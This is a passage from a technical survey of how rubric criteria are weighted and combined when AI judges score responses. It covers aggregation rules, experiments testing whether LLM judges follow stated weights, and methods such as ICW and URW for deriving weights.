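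Another option is to group the criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with the wording of the criteria unchanged. The score on the physicians' separate criteria was 34.9 with grouping, against 26.0 with the weighted sum, but well below the untrained model's 54.1. Asking the judge for one overall score on the same checklist did about as well (36.7), so the improvement may not come from strict grouping. The choice of groups can also decide the winner. If the dose and the interaction form one group and the other three criteria form another, A wins 6 to 4. If the dose is grouped with the doctor criterion instead, and the interaction with plain words and length, neither answer completes a group and they tie at zero.

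### Priority orders

In a strict priority order, or lexicographic method, a criterion matters only when responses tie on all the more important ones. *SPA* (2025) uses this idea to put harmlessness before helpfulness, although it only approximates the order in training. A wins the medication comparison because the dose comes first. Copies of a criterion have no effect, and a new criterion at the bottom can only break ties. But a new criterion at the top can reverse any preference between responses that differ on it.

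For pass/fail criteria, a priority order is equivalent to a weighted sum with very unequal weights. For the medication rubric, weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as the priority order, because each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. With 14 criteria, the top weight would have to be 8,192 times the lowest. The priority order is insensitive to weights only because the rubric's writers have already committed to a very unequal set.

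On a graded scale, the smallest difference on the first criterion overrides all the other criteria, even if it is only noise in the judge's score. Ignoring small differences to prevent this can produce cycles. Suppose three answers score 90, 86 and 82 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for safety advice, and differences of up to 5 in accuracy count as ties. On safety advice, the second answer beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on accuracy because they differ by 8.

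### The worst criterion score

Judging each response by its lowest score prevents a high score on one criterion from compensating for a low score on another. This rule needs no weights, and copies of a criterion don't affect it. The ranking also stays the same under any recoding that applies to all criteria alike. In the 1-to-5 example, B's lowest level is above A's under both codings. But the rule assumes that levels are comparable across criteria, so that a 2 for brevity is as bad as a 2 for the dose.

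The rule can favour balanced responses that no weighted sum would choose. If three responses score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), one of the first two always has the highest weighted sum, but the third has the best worst score. Hamel and Kostner rank each option by how many others it beats under its least favourable weights, and they show that this ranking can also put a balanced option first. But in their example the balanced option comes first only after they add three options that it dominates, and adding them elsewhere could have put a different option first.

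When criteria are pass/fail, scoring each response by its worst criterion produces mostly ties. A response with a 90% chance of passing each of 14 independent criteria passes them all only 23% of the time. Adding a criterion that both responses fail turns any preference into a tie, whereas a weighted sum would keep their order. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merging all the criteria into one pass/fail item gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups, so the policy had nothing to learn from those groups.

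### Penalties and clipping

Penalties are less drastic than gates. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule in which criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points. Like Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, the rule divides by the positive points only and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

Their example concerns a haemophilia patient whose bleeding does not stop. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help at once, 7 for recommending fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and it loses 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response they evaluate only recommends fluids, so it totals −3 out of 25, which is clipped to 0. A response that did nothing useful would total −10 and also be clipped to 0. Because the two emergency criteria overlap, telling the user to call for help at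 once changes the total by 20 points, twice the highest weight on the scale.

A penalty works as a veto only if it exceeds everything the response can gain elsewhere. Clipping scores cannot reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, but it can make them tie, which removes the distinction between useless and harmful answers. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, leaves scores unclipped to keep that distinction.

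Clipping negative scores to zero can reverse the order of two models when their scores are averaged over prompts. Suppose one model scores −0.4 and 0.6 on two prompts, and another scores 0.2 on both. Without clipping, the second model leads by 0.2 to 0.1, but clipping each response's score before averaging puts the first ahead by 0.3 to 0.2. Clipping practice varies even across HealthBench and a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. *OPD Before RL* (2026) allows negative HealthBench scores, while *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional clips only the final mean.

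Rewording penalties as rewards preserves the order of models within a prompt but also affects averages across prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewords HealthBench's penalties this way and adds their points to the denominator, which raises the scores. The larger denominator also shrinks the differences between models on prompts with many penalties, so those prompts have less influence on which model has the higher average.

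### Outranking with a veto

ELECTRE, a family of outranking methods from the 1960s onwards, tests whether there is enough support for the claim that one option is at least as good as another. Concordance is the share of total weight on criteria where the claim holds. Discordance measures how badly the option loses on its worst criterion. The claim is accepted if concordance is high enough and discordance low enough, though in some versions a large loss on a single criterion is enough to reject it.

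In the medication example, the criteria that A wins carry 60% of the weight and those that B wins carry 40%. ELECTRE II's discordance formula doesn't suit pass/fail criteria, because every loss is the largest possible. With a discordance limit below 1, a response could outrank another only if it lost on no criterion. It works better to apply a veto to the dose alone, so that a response that fails the dose criterion can't outrank one that passes it. With a threshold of 55%, A then outranks B as long as the dose weight is at least 2.9. Below that, the method makes no recommendation. The veto still prevents B from outranking A, so changing the weights can remove the preference for A but can't reverse it.

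Turning these pairwise results into a ranking creates new problems. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, reanalysed a choice between five sites for an Irish wastewater plant. One site came first, but when they made a lower-ranked site worse on every criterion, two sites tied for first. They explain how this can happen with three options, A, B and C. A strongly outranks C, B outranks C only weakly, and A and B are otherwise equal, so A ranks first. If C gets worse, B also strongly outranks it, and A loses its advantage.

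In this test, the best option changed in six of ten published applications, and nine gave inconsistent results when Wang and Triantaphyllou compared the options two at a time. In random problems, the irregularities became more common as the number of options grew, which is a concern for groups of 8 or 16 responses. Figueira and Roy (2009) dispute the interpretation of these results in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*, but a training algorithm that needs a ranking would still receive an unstable one. A developer who only needs preference pairs could skip the ranking step and discard pairs in which neither response outranks the other.

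### Stability against intended values

Insensitivity to weights doesn't by itself make a rule good, because a rule that gave every response the same score would never reverse a preference. The rubric's writers can choose between rules by judging a few pairs of responses. Suppose one medication answer gives only the correct dose and another does everything else but gets the dose wrong. The weighted sum scores the second higher, 6 to 4, while a gate and a priority order both rank the first higher. If the writers also prefer the first, the weighted sum misrepresents their values, and raising the dose weight above 6 would correct it only until someone added more criteria.

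A second pair of answers can show where a stricter rule goes too far. Both give the correct dose, but the first also warns of the interaction, while the second says when to see a doctor, uses plain words and is short. A priority order that ranks the interaction second always favours the first answer. The rubric's weights favour the second answer by 8 to 6, and many writers would want to weigh these points against each other.

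Writers who hold both views can use a gate on the dose and a weighted sum for everything else, which fits their views better than either rule alone. Scores are then sensitive to the weights only where the writers accept trade-offs. They would still need to check the dose verdict carefully, because a single mistake there can now reduce a response's score to zero.

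## Do AI judges apply the weights a rubric gives them?

Explicit aggregation applies the rubric's weights exactly. In implicit aggregation, the weights are only text in the judge's prompt, and the judge might not apply them.

Suppose such a judge prefers answer B in the medication example, although the rubric's weights favour A by 6 to 4. The judge may have ignored the weights and counted the criteria each answer passed, which favours B by 3 to 2. It may have mistaken B's wrong dose for a correct one. Or the rubric's writers may never have stated the weights, leaving the judge to choose its own trade-off. The verdict is the same in each case, so telling these failures apart requires an experiment.

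### When only the weights decide

*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, by the independent researcher Uyar, describes a test in which only the weights can determine the winner. Each item contains two short biographies of the same person, built from facts in the Wikidata database. Both are true and give the same occupation, but each adds a fact the other lacks. In one item, the first biography names happiness as a field of work and the second names management. The rubric gives one of these facts more weight, so the biography that mentions it should win.

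Uyar then swaps the weights, which should make the other biography win, and also rewords the original rubric twice without changing its meaning. Uyar shows the judge the biographies in both orders and averages the results. The table covers 600 items.

| Result | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the original weights | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Of those, also correct after the swap | 74.0% | 42.9% |
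| Of those, also correct under both rewordings | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| Correct under all four rubrics | 49.8% | 21.7% |

Llama usually fails to change its answer correctly when the weights change. A developer who tested it only under the original weights would see 73% accuracy and might conclude that it follows the rubric.

Much of the problem comes from the order of presentation. Llama's choice depended on which biography came first in 94% of comparisons, and Qwen's in 29%. A stricter instruction to follow the rubric raised Qwen's score on all four rubrics to 67.0% but lowered Llama's to 13.2%, and Llama then picked the first biography 99.4% of the time. Order doesn't explain everything, because on items where it did not affect Qwen's choices, Qwen's accuracy under all four rubrics was still 21.7 percentage points below its accuracy under the original one.

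These are small models from 2024, and Uyar read their choice from the probabilities of the letters A and B, so the models could not reason before choosing. The percentages are a poor guide to current judges, but a developer can easily run the weight-swap test on any judge.

### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test what a judge does when the rubric doesn't settle the trade-off between criteria. A program generates simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting units, and responses that pass or fail each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program also checks every response, so the correct verdicts are known.

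In the main test, the judge sees only a list stating, for each criterion, whether A alone passes, B alone passes or the two are the same. It doesn't see the responses themselves. Its instructions are to choose a winner if one response dominates, to answer "equal" if the two are the same on all five criteria, and to answer "underdetermined" if each response is better on at least one criterion. It must not use weights, priorities or majority voting. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 have a dominant response, 289 are equal and 1,345 are conflicts.

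Pan and colleagues tested six open models with reasoning switched off or absent. All six answered every dominance and equality case correctly, so they could read the lists. But they still chose winners in many of the conflict cases.

| Model | Conflicts in which it chose a winner | Same response chosen after swapping A and B | First position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.8% | 0 | 0 |
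| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 | 766 |

The last two columns count conflicts. In the remaining conflicts, the model chose a winner in only one order or in neither.

In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response in both orders, it chose the one that passed more criteria. The prompt had forbidden this kind of majority vote, which in effect gives every criterion equal weight.

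The 577 cases are about 7% of the 8,070 combinations of model and conflict, so they don't show that majority voting explains all the unsupported choices. Response order also mattered. GLM-4-9B picked whichever response came first in 766 conflicts, and Mistral chose a winner only when the majority response came first. No model made a stable choice in any of the 518 conflicts where the vote was tied.

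AI judges are rarely told to withhold a verdict, so Pan and colleagues also used an ordinary prompt, in which they showed the responses, asked which was better overall and allowed a tie. On the 849 conflicts that their partial order of the criteria did not resolve, the models chose a winner 97–100% of the time.

These choices didn't come from a consistent set of hidden weights. In a separate set of 895 such conflicts, the best-fitting weights failed to explain 13–32% of choices, depending on the model. Reversing the order of the criteria changed 8–17% of verdicts, and swapping the responses changed 22–65%, after allowing for variation between identical runs. So asking what weights an implicit judge uses may be misleading, because the judge may not use fixed weights.

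### What reasoning changes

Reasoning almost eliminated the rule violations. Pan and colleagues presented all 243 possible lists of five entries, 180 of which are conflicts, in three formats, in both orders and with three random seeds. With reasoning switched on, three models chose a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicting lists. Qwen3-8B missed an entry in one case, and in the other EXAONE identified a four-to-one conflict but still picked the majority response.

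With reasoning switched off, the same models broke the rule in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments, or 21%. The format made a large difference. Qwen3-8B chose a winner in 79% of conflicts when it read a list of labels, but only 8% when it read the same information in a table with one row per criterion.

Pan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol applied a stated rule more reliably than it noticed that a rule was missing. They gave it the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 presentations. With the explicit rule, it withheld a verdict in all 400. When they removed the rule and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, it chose a winner in 176 presentations (44%), even though "underdetermined" was still an allowed answer.

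| Criteria won by each response | Presentations | Winner chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 8 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 103 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 35 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 23 | 96% |

When one response won more criteria than the other and GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner, it always picked the response that won more criteria. It stated the premise behind its choice in 52 of the 176 cases, most often that one response met more criteria. It stated no premise in 119 cases, and the other five were ambiguous. Pan and colleagues call making such a choice without stating the premise "silent value completion".

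When someone asks a judge for an overall assessment without saying which criteria matter more, counting criteria is a sensible default. But a developer who stores only the verdict can't tell that it depends on equal weights, and would not know to check it if the weights changed.

The simplicity of these tasks may also partly explain the silence. Pan and colleagues repeated the test on 73 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between answers to real requests. GPT-6.1-sol reported a conflict in 37 presentations and chose a winner in 36 of them, but it stated its premise in 29.

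### When the verdicts on the criteria are wrong

A judge can follow the rule perfectly and still reach a result that the rubric's writers would reject. For 23 of the MultiPref pairs, four people agreed that each answer was better on some criterion. Pan and colleagues had four reasoning models compare the answers in these pairs on each criterion and then apply the explicit rule, under which no pair should have a winner. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid outputs, and three Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29.

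None of them broke the rule. In every case, the winner dominated in the model's own comparisons, so those comparisons showed no conflict where all four people had found one.

Pan and colleagues tested how much depends on who scores the criteria by using only human ratings. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each gives an overall preference. The researchers predicted each person's overall preference first from that person's own criterion scores and then from the average scores of the other three, naming a winner only if one answer dominated the other. On the 2,707 comparisons where both methods named a winner and the person had a preference, predictions from the person's own scores were wrong 16 times (0.6%), while predictions from the others' averages were wrong 780 times (28.8%).

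In a similar test on 2,175 comparisons, predictions from a person's own scores were wrong 0.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the average of their peers' scores and 29.9% for a single peer's scores. Averaging therefore did not cause the higher error rate.

The 0.6% is probably too low, because someone who has already decided that an answer is better may score it higher on every criterion, which would make the criterion scores agree with the overall preference. The 28.8% includes real differences of opinion between people, so it is not an error rate. Still, a program applied the same rule without mistakes in both conditions, so changing the source of the scores reversed more than a quarter of the predictions.

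AI judges also often disagree with people on individual criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five judges with human labels, one criterion at a time. The judges were Jev (the text classifier that Rajput and colleagues tested), a similar model called the Decider, and three lower-priced language models. On pass/fail criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched the human label 70–81% of the time.

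The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, but would have repeated only about half if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated them. Some of the shared errors on graded criteria may have arisen because the human raters worked from different versions of the rubrics. Even so, agreement between several AI judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

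Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, report much worse results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a medical response the same and reversed the criterion, which they expected to reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another. When they kept the criterion the same and compared a response written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

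These figures probably overstate the problem. If the criterion "recommends aspirin" becomes "advises against aspirin", a response that never mentions aspirin fails both, so an unchanged verdict is correct. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, and may have made mistakes that the researchers' manual check missed.

### Can criterion scores explain the overall score?

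Several studies estimate the weights a judge applies by finding those that best predict its overall scores from its criterion scores. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the overall scores that the fitted formula explains. An R² of 1 means that the formula reproduces every overall score.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. The table gives the share of variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion scores did not explain, even when the formula allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

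| Judge | Unexplained without reasoning | Unexplained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60–61% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87–91% | 71% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret this as judges deviating from their own rubric. But they stated no weights in the prompt and instead told the judge to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in poetry would be following these instructions, but a single formula for all questions would explain its scores poorly. Random variation and answers that the program could not read also count as unexplained.

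*What makes the whole?*, a paper by Bhat and Varma at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Criterion scores explained 75.5–93.4% of the variation in overall scores (R²). However, the models and people ranked the criteria by importance very differently. The rank correlation between them (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Bhat and Varma also made responses worse on one criterion and found that a high R² did not guarantee that the scores would respond properly.

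Rubric structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined criteria as model choice did. This could help explain why the two studies disagree, since they used different rubrics, tasks and scales.

### Why a good fit can hide the wrong weights

A high R² shows that some set of weights predicts the overall score, but not necessarily the set in the rubric. Suppose a judge adds up the five medication criteria with equal weights instead of the stated weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. A formula with fitted weights would still predict the judge's totals with an R² of 1.

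Comparing the judge's totals with the rubric's own totals is a better test, but it can also miss the problem. If all k criteria vary equally and every two have the same correlation ρ, the share of variation that the two totals have in common is

R² = W²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (k[(1 − ρ)V + ρW²])

Here W is the sum of the rubric's weights and V is the sum of their squares. For the medication weights, W is 10 and V is 26. The last column of the table gives the share of response pairs that the two sets of weights would rank differently if the scores were normally distributed.

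| Correlation between criteria | R² between the totals | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 4% |

When scores on different criteria have a correlation of 0.5, a judge that ignores the weights produces totals that match the correct ones with an R² of 0.95. The weights hardly matter for most responses, because most are good or bad on several criteria at once. The errors occur on responses that do well on some criteria and badly on others, where the rubric's writers were relying on the weights to decide the score.

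Feuer and colleagues found that rankings on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. The benchmark computes its final scores by converting the judgments to Elo ratings, like those in chess. These final scores fitted the criterion scores almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, even though the fits for individual judgments in the table above were poor.

A judge could also settle on the overall score first, then mark up every criterion if that score is high. The criterion scores would then predict the overall score without having produced it. Only an intervention, such as swapping the weights or making the response worse on one criterion, can distinguish this from a judge that actually combines the criterion scores.

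### Fitted weights and rubric prompts

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for 21 language models acting as judges. Each model compared 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness, in separate calls. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61.

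In one example, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found plan A more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall. Across the dataset, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons.

Cao and colleagues conclude that judges mostly agree on the attributes of the responses but weight them differently. The average agreement is somewhat too high because it excludes comparisons in which either judge changed its answer when the responses were reordered. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, it was 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy.

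The researchers then compared two ways of making judges agree with a dataset's reference labels. One put the six most important attributes into the prompt as a rubric. The other, which they call reweighting, kept the judge's attribute comparisons and used training data to fit new weights for the same six attributes. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent on new pairs. The last column shows how closely the judge's fitted weights matched the target weights before and after adding the rubric to the prompt, where 100 is a perfect match.

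| Judge | No adaptation | Rubric prompt | Reweighting | Match to target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 69.9 → 71.9 |

The rubric prompt improved every judge and moved the weights of three towards the target. Qwen3.5-4B became more accurate even though its weights moved further from the target, so better agreement with labels doesn't prove that a judge uses the intended weights.

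Reweighting had an advantage because it used numerical weights, while the rubric only named the attributes. The comparison therefore can't show whether judges would apply numerical weights if given them. Adding the fitted weights to the prompt would test this.

### What explicit aggregation repairs

Explicit aggregation removes any doubt about whether the judge used the stated weights, and it stops the weighting from drifting between versions of the same response. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied travel plans for groups of two to eight people, where each person's satisfaction works like a criterion. They rewrote each plan 55 times, changing the wording, order or format but not the content. Gemini 3 Flash rated each person's satisfaction and set how much each person counted.

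The weights varied between rewrites even though the group stayed the same. In groups of eight, this variation shifted a plan's score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across its rewrites. Because the weights always sum to 1, the variation has no effect when everyone is equally satisfied, and its effect grows as satisfaction becomes more uneven. Scores are therefore most vulnerable here, too, when criteria conflict.

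Replacing the judge's weights with equal ones reduced the variance of the scores from 0.96 to 0.72 for groups of eight, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for groups of five. Most of the variance came from the satisfaction ratings, which fixed weights leave unchanged. Explicit aggregation can also produce more variable scores than a single overall rating. For groups of eight, a pass/fail checklist totaled by a program had a variance of 2.22, compared with 1.57 for a single overall score.

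When a rubric leaves a trade-off open, explicit aggregation shows that a decision is missing, because someone has to enter the weights. They may still do so without thinking about them. Software that defaults to equal weights imposes the same majority rule that the models in TradeoffBench followed, though the rule is at least on record. A program can also leave a pair undecided unless the preference holds under all admissible weights, which makes it a necessary preference.

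Even with the correct weights and arithmetic, mistaken verdicts can often change the result. If each of the ten verdicts in the medication example has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, A wins only 62% of the time, B wins 27% and the rest are ties. That 20% is close to the error rates that Rao and Callison-Burch found on pass/fail criteria.

AI judges share so many errors that a vote among several of them may not help much. Checking the most important criterion by other means could help more. If a pharmacist or a drug database made both dose verdicts reliable, and the other eight verdicts stayed as error-prone as before, A would win 89% of the time and B 2%.

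## Where do the weights come from, and how much does the choice matter?

Under the medication rubric's weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an answer loses four times as many points for a wrong dose as for exceeding 150 words. Experts can set these weights, a language model can propose them, or a program can estimate them from data. Many developers weight every criterion equally, which is also a choice.

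### Experts, data and models

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, weights 129 criteria by its creators' judgment. It gives each category a fixed weight and divides that weight among the criteria inside, so splitting a check into finer ones doesn't give its category more points. Within a category, it gives less weight to criteria that an agent can meet just by preserving existing material.

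A panel of other experts can check such weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes comparing the weights with each criterion's content validity ratio, which is 1 if every panel member calls the criterion essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Suppose a panel has ten members, and all ten call the dose criterion essential, nine the interaction criterion, six the doctor criterion, three the plain-words criterion and one the length limit. The ratios are then 1, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, and their rank correlation with the rubric's weights is 0.95.

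The paper also measures how much of the score a response can keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel calls essential. In the medication rubric, a response that leaves out only the interaction or the doctor keeps 80%. The rubric's writers may find that too generous, even though their weights are in nearly the right order.

Researchers can sometimes infer the weights from grades that people have already given. The RiceChem dataset has verdicts on 27 criteria for chemistry exam answers, but no weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch fitted weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' scores. For three of the four exam questions, these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the scores. Fitting weights to preferences can take far more data, because each preference indicates only which response is better. Cao and colleagues used 35,156 training pairs to fit theirs.

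Language models are a cheaper source of weights. The rubric generator in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) writes roughly 13 criteria per question and gives critical ones a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Shen and colleagues argue that weights from a model help only if one criterion clearly dominates and the model can reliably identify it.

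Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that shifts weight towards groups of criteria the policy keeps failing, within limits meant to preserve the rubric's priorities.

### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

A model that weights a whole rubric at once has to compare every criterion with all the others. Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which *Not All Criteria Matter* introduced in October 2026, has the model compare two criteria at a time and combines the results using Saaty's AHP. For each comparison, the model receives the user's prompt, the full rubric and the two criteria, and chooses the one that should carry more weight, or neither. It doesn't receive any responses, so adding a response can't change the weights, unlike in Belton and Gear's example.

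ICW asks each question in both orders and records a winner only if the two answers agree. A program then fills in a comparison matrix, where each entry is a fixed ratio α if the row's criterion is more important than the column's, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 otherwise. For example, if α is 3 and the model ranks the dose above the interaction, and both above plain words, the entry is 3 wherever the row's criterion ranks higher and 1/3 wherever it ranks lower.

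| | Dose | Interaction | Plain words | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Interaction | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Plain words | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the column of positive numbers w for which

A w = λ w

Here A is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. If the comparisons were perfectly consistent, every entry would equal the ratio of two weights, and λ would equal the number of criteria. With three criteria, the weights are easier to compute because they are proportional to the cube root of each row's product. These roots are 2.08, 1 and 0.48, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

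In this example λ is 3.136, slightly above 3. Saaty's consistency index is (λ − k)/(k − 1) for k criteria, which is 0.068 here. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index of random three-by-three matrices, gives a consistency ratio of 0.12.

Saaty's usual limit is 0.10, so this matrix would fail, although the three judgments don't contradict each other. If the dose counts three times as much as the interaction, and the interaction three times as much as plain words, the dose should count nine times as much as plain words, but ICW can only enter 3. With α at 2, the same judgments have a ratio of 0.05 and pass. *Not All Criteria Matter* acknowledges this side effect and proves that the weights still preserve the order of the criteria when the judgments don't contradict each other. If the model instead ranked plain words above the dose, the three judgments would form a cycle. With α at 3, the consistency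 ratio would then be 1.15 and all three weights would be equal.

When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the model compares every pair again, this time with its earlier judgments and reasons in view. ICW keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. A low ratio means the judgments agree with each other, but they can still be wrong. A model that answered "neither" to every question would have a perfect ratio of 0 and return equal weights.

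The choice of α alone can determine which answer is preferred. Suppose one answer passes only the correct-dose criterion, while another passes only the other two. With α at 3, the first wins by 0.58 to 0.42. With α at 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and the second wins by 0.51 to 0.49. The ranking reverses at an α of about 2.06.

The relative weight of two criteria also depends on which other criteria are in the rubric. If the rubric contained only the dose and the interaction, and α were 3, the dose would count three times as much as the interaction. Adding a third criterion, plain words, lowers that to 2.08 times, even though the model's comparison of the first two hasn't changed.

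For a rubric with k criteria, each round takes k(k − 1) calls, or 182 for 14 criteria. A developer needs to do this only once per prompt, because all responses to that prompt share the same weights.

### Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts

Pan, Yang and colleagues base weights on how certain the judge seems. In their method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), they ask the judge about each criterion in six paraphrases and take the majority verdict. They then compare the disagreement among the six answers with a calibration set of about 2,000 verdicts whose correct labels are known.

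A calibration verdict's error is the absolute difference between the share of paraphrases that returned a pass and the correct label (1 for pass, 0 for fail). A new verdict's error is the share of paraphrases whose result differed from the majority's. The new verdict's weight is approximately the share of calibration verdicts with an error at least as large.

A unanimous verdict therefore always has a weight of 1, but the weight can fall steeply when paraphrases disagree. If 75% of the calibration verdicts were unanimous and correct, a single dissenting paraphrase would lower the weight to 0.25.

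Pan, Yang and colleagues prove that the method rarely gives correct verdicts a low weight. For instance, the chance that a verdict is correct and has a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%, as long as the new cases resemble the calibration set. There is no guarantee that wrong verdicts get a low weight. If the judge makes the same mistake in all six paraphrases, the mistake gets full weight.

URW replaces equal weights, so it doesn't measure importance. A developer might therefore multiply each rubric weight by its URW weight. Suppose the judge is unanimous on every medication verdict except the two about the dose, each of which has one dissenting answer. The dose then counts for 4 × 0.25 = 1 point and B wins by 4 to 3, so two dissenting answers out of 60 have reversed the preference.

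### Should reliability change importance?

An uncertain verdict carries less information, and we can measure how much less with expected values. Suppose the judge passes A and fails B on the dose, and each verdict has a probability q of being right. The expected difference between the answers on this criterion is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the dose contributes 4(2q − 1) points to the expected margin. If the other verdicts are certain, A stays ahead if q is above 75%. At 90%, the dose contributes 3.2 points and A leads by 1.2.

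The URW example counts the dose for only 1 point, which would be right if q, the probability that the verdict is correct, were 62.5%. But URW's weight is a rank within the calibration set, so a developer can't calculate q from it.

In the expected-value calculation, a correct dose is still worth 4 points, and the only uncertainty is whether the answer has earned them. Pan, Yang and colleagues note that format checks are usually clear-cut, while tone, helpfulness and quality of content are harder to judge. Weighting criteria by certainty will therefore tend to favour format over content. If an important verdict is uncertain, checking it or leaving the pair undecided seems safer than lowering the criterion's weight.

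URW can also violate dominance because it computes separate weights for each response. Suppose A passes the first two of three criteria and B passes only the first. On the third criterion, the judge's votes to fail A are unanimous, but one vote passes B. On the second, one vote differs from the rest for each response.

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
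| A | Pass, weight 1 | Pass, weight 0.25 | Fail, weight 1 | 1.25/2.25 = 0.56 |
| B | Pass, weight 1 | Fail, weight 0.25 | Fail, weight 0.25 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |

B ranks higher, although A dominates it. Using the same positive weights for both responses would prevent this.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) weights each criterion by its discrimination, a measure from the statistics of exams that describes how sharply a pass separates good responses from poor ones. In the simpler version of the method, these weights are the same for all responses to a prompt, so positive weights preserve dominance. When two responses are each better on some criterion, their order can still differ from the order under the rubric's points. A criterion that nearly every response meets may discriminate poorly and still be essential.

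### What the experiments found

Several experiments changed only the weights and measured how often the judge chose the correct or preferred response.

| Weights compared | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Numbers from a model against equal weights, *Not All Criteria Matter* | −0.9 to +0.8 |
| Numbers from a model against equal weights, Shen and colleagues | +1.4 to +2.4 |
| Importance levels from a model against equal weights | +0.1 to +2.6 |
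| ICW against equal weights | +1.3 to +4.2 |
| URW against equal weights, with the same majority verdicts | +1.3 to +7.7 |

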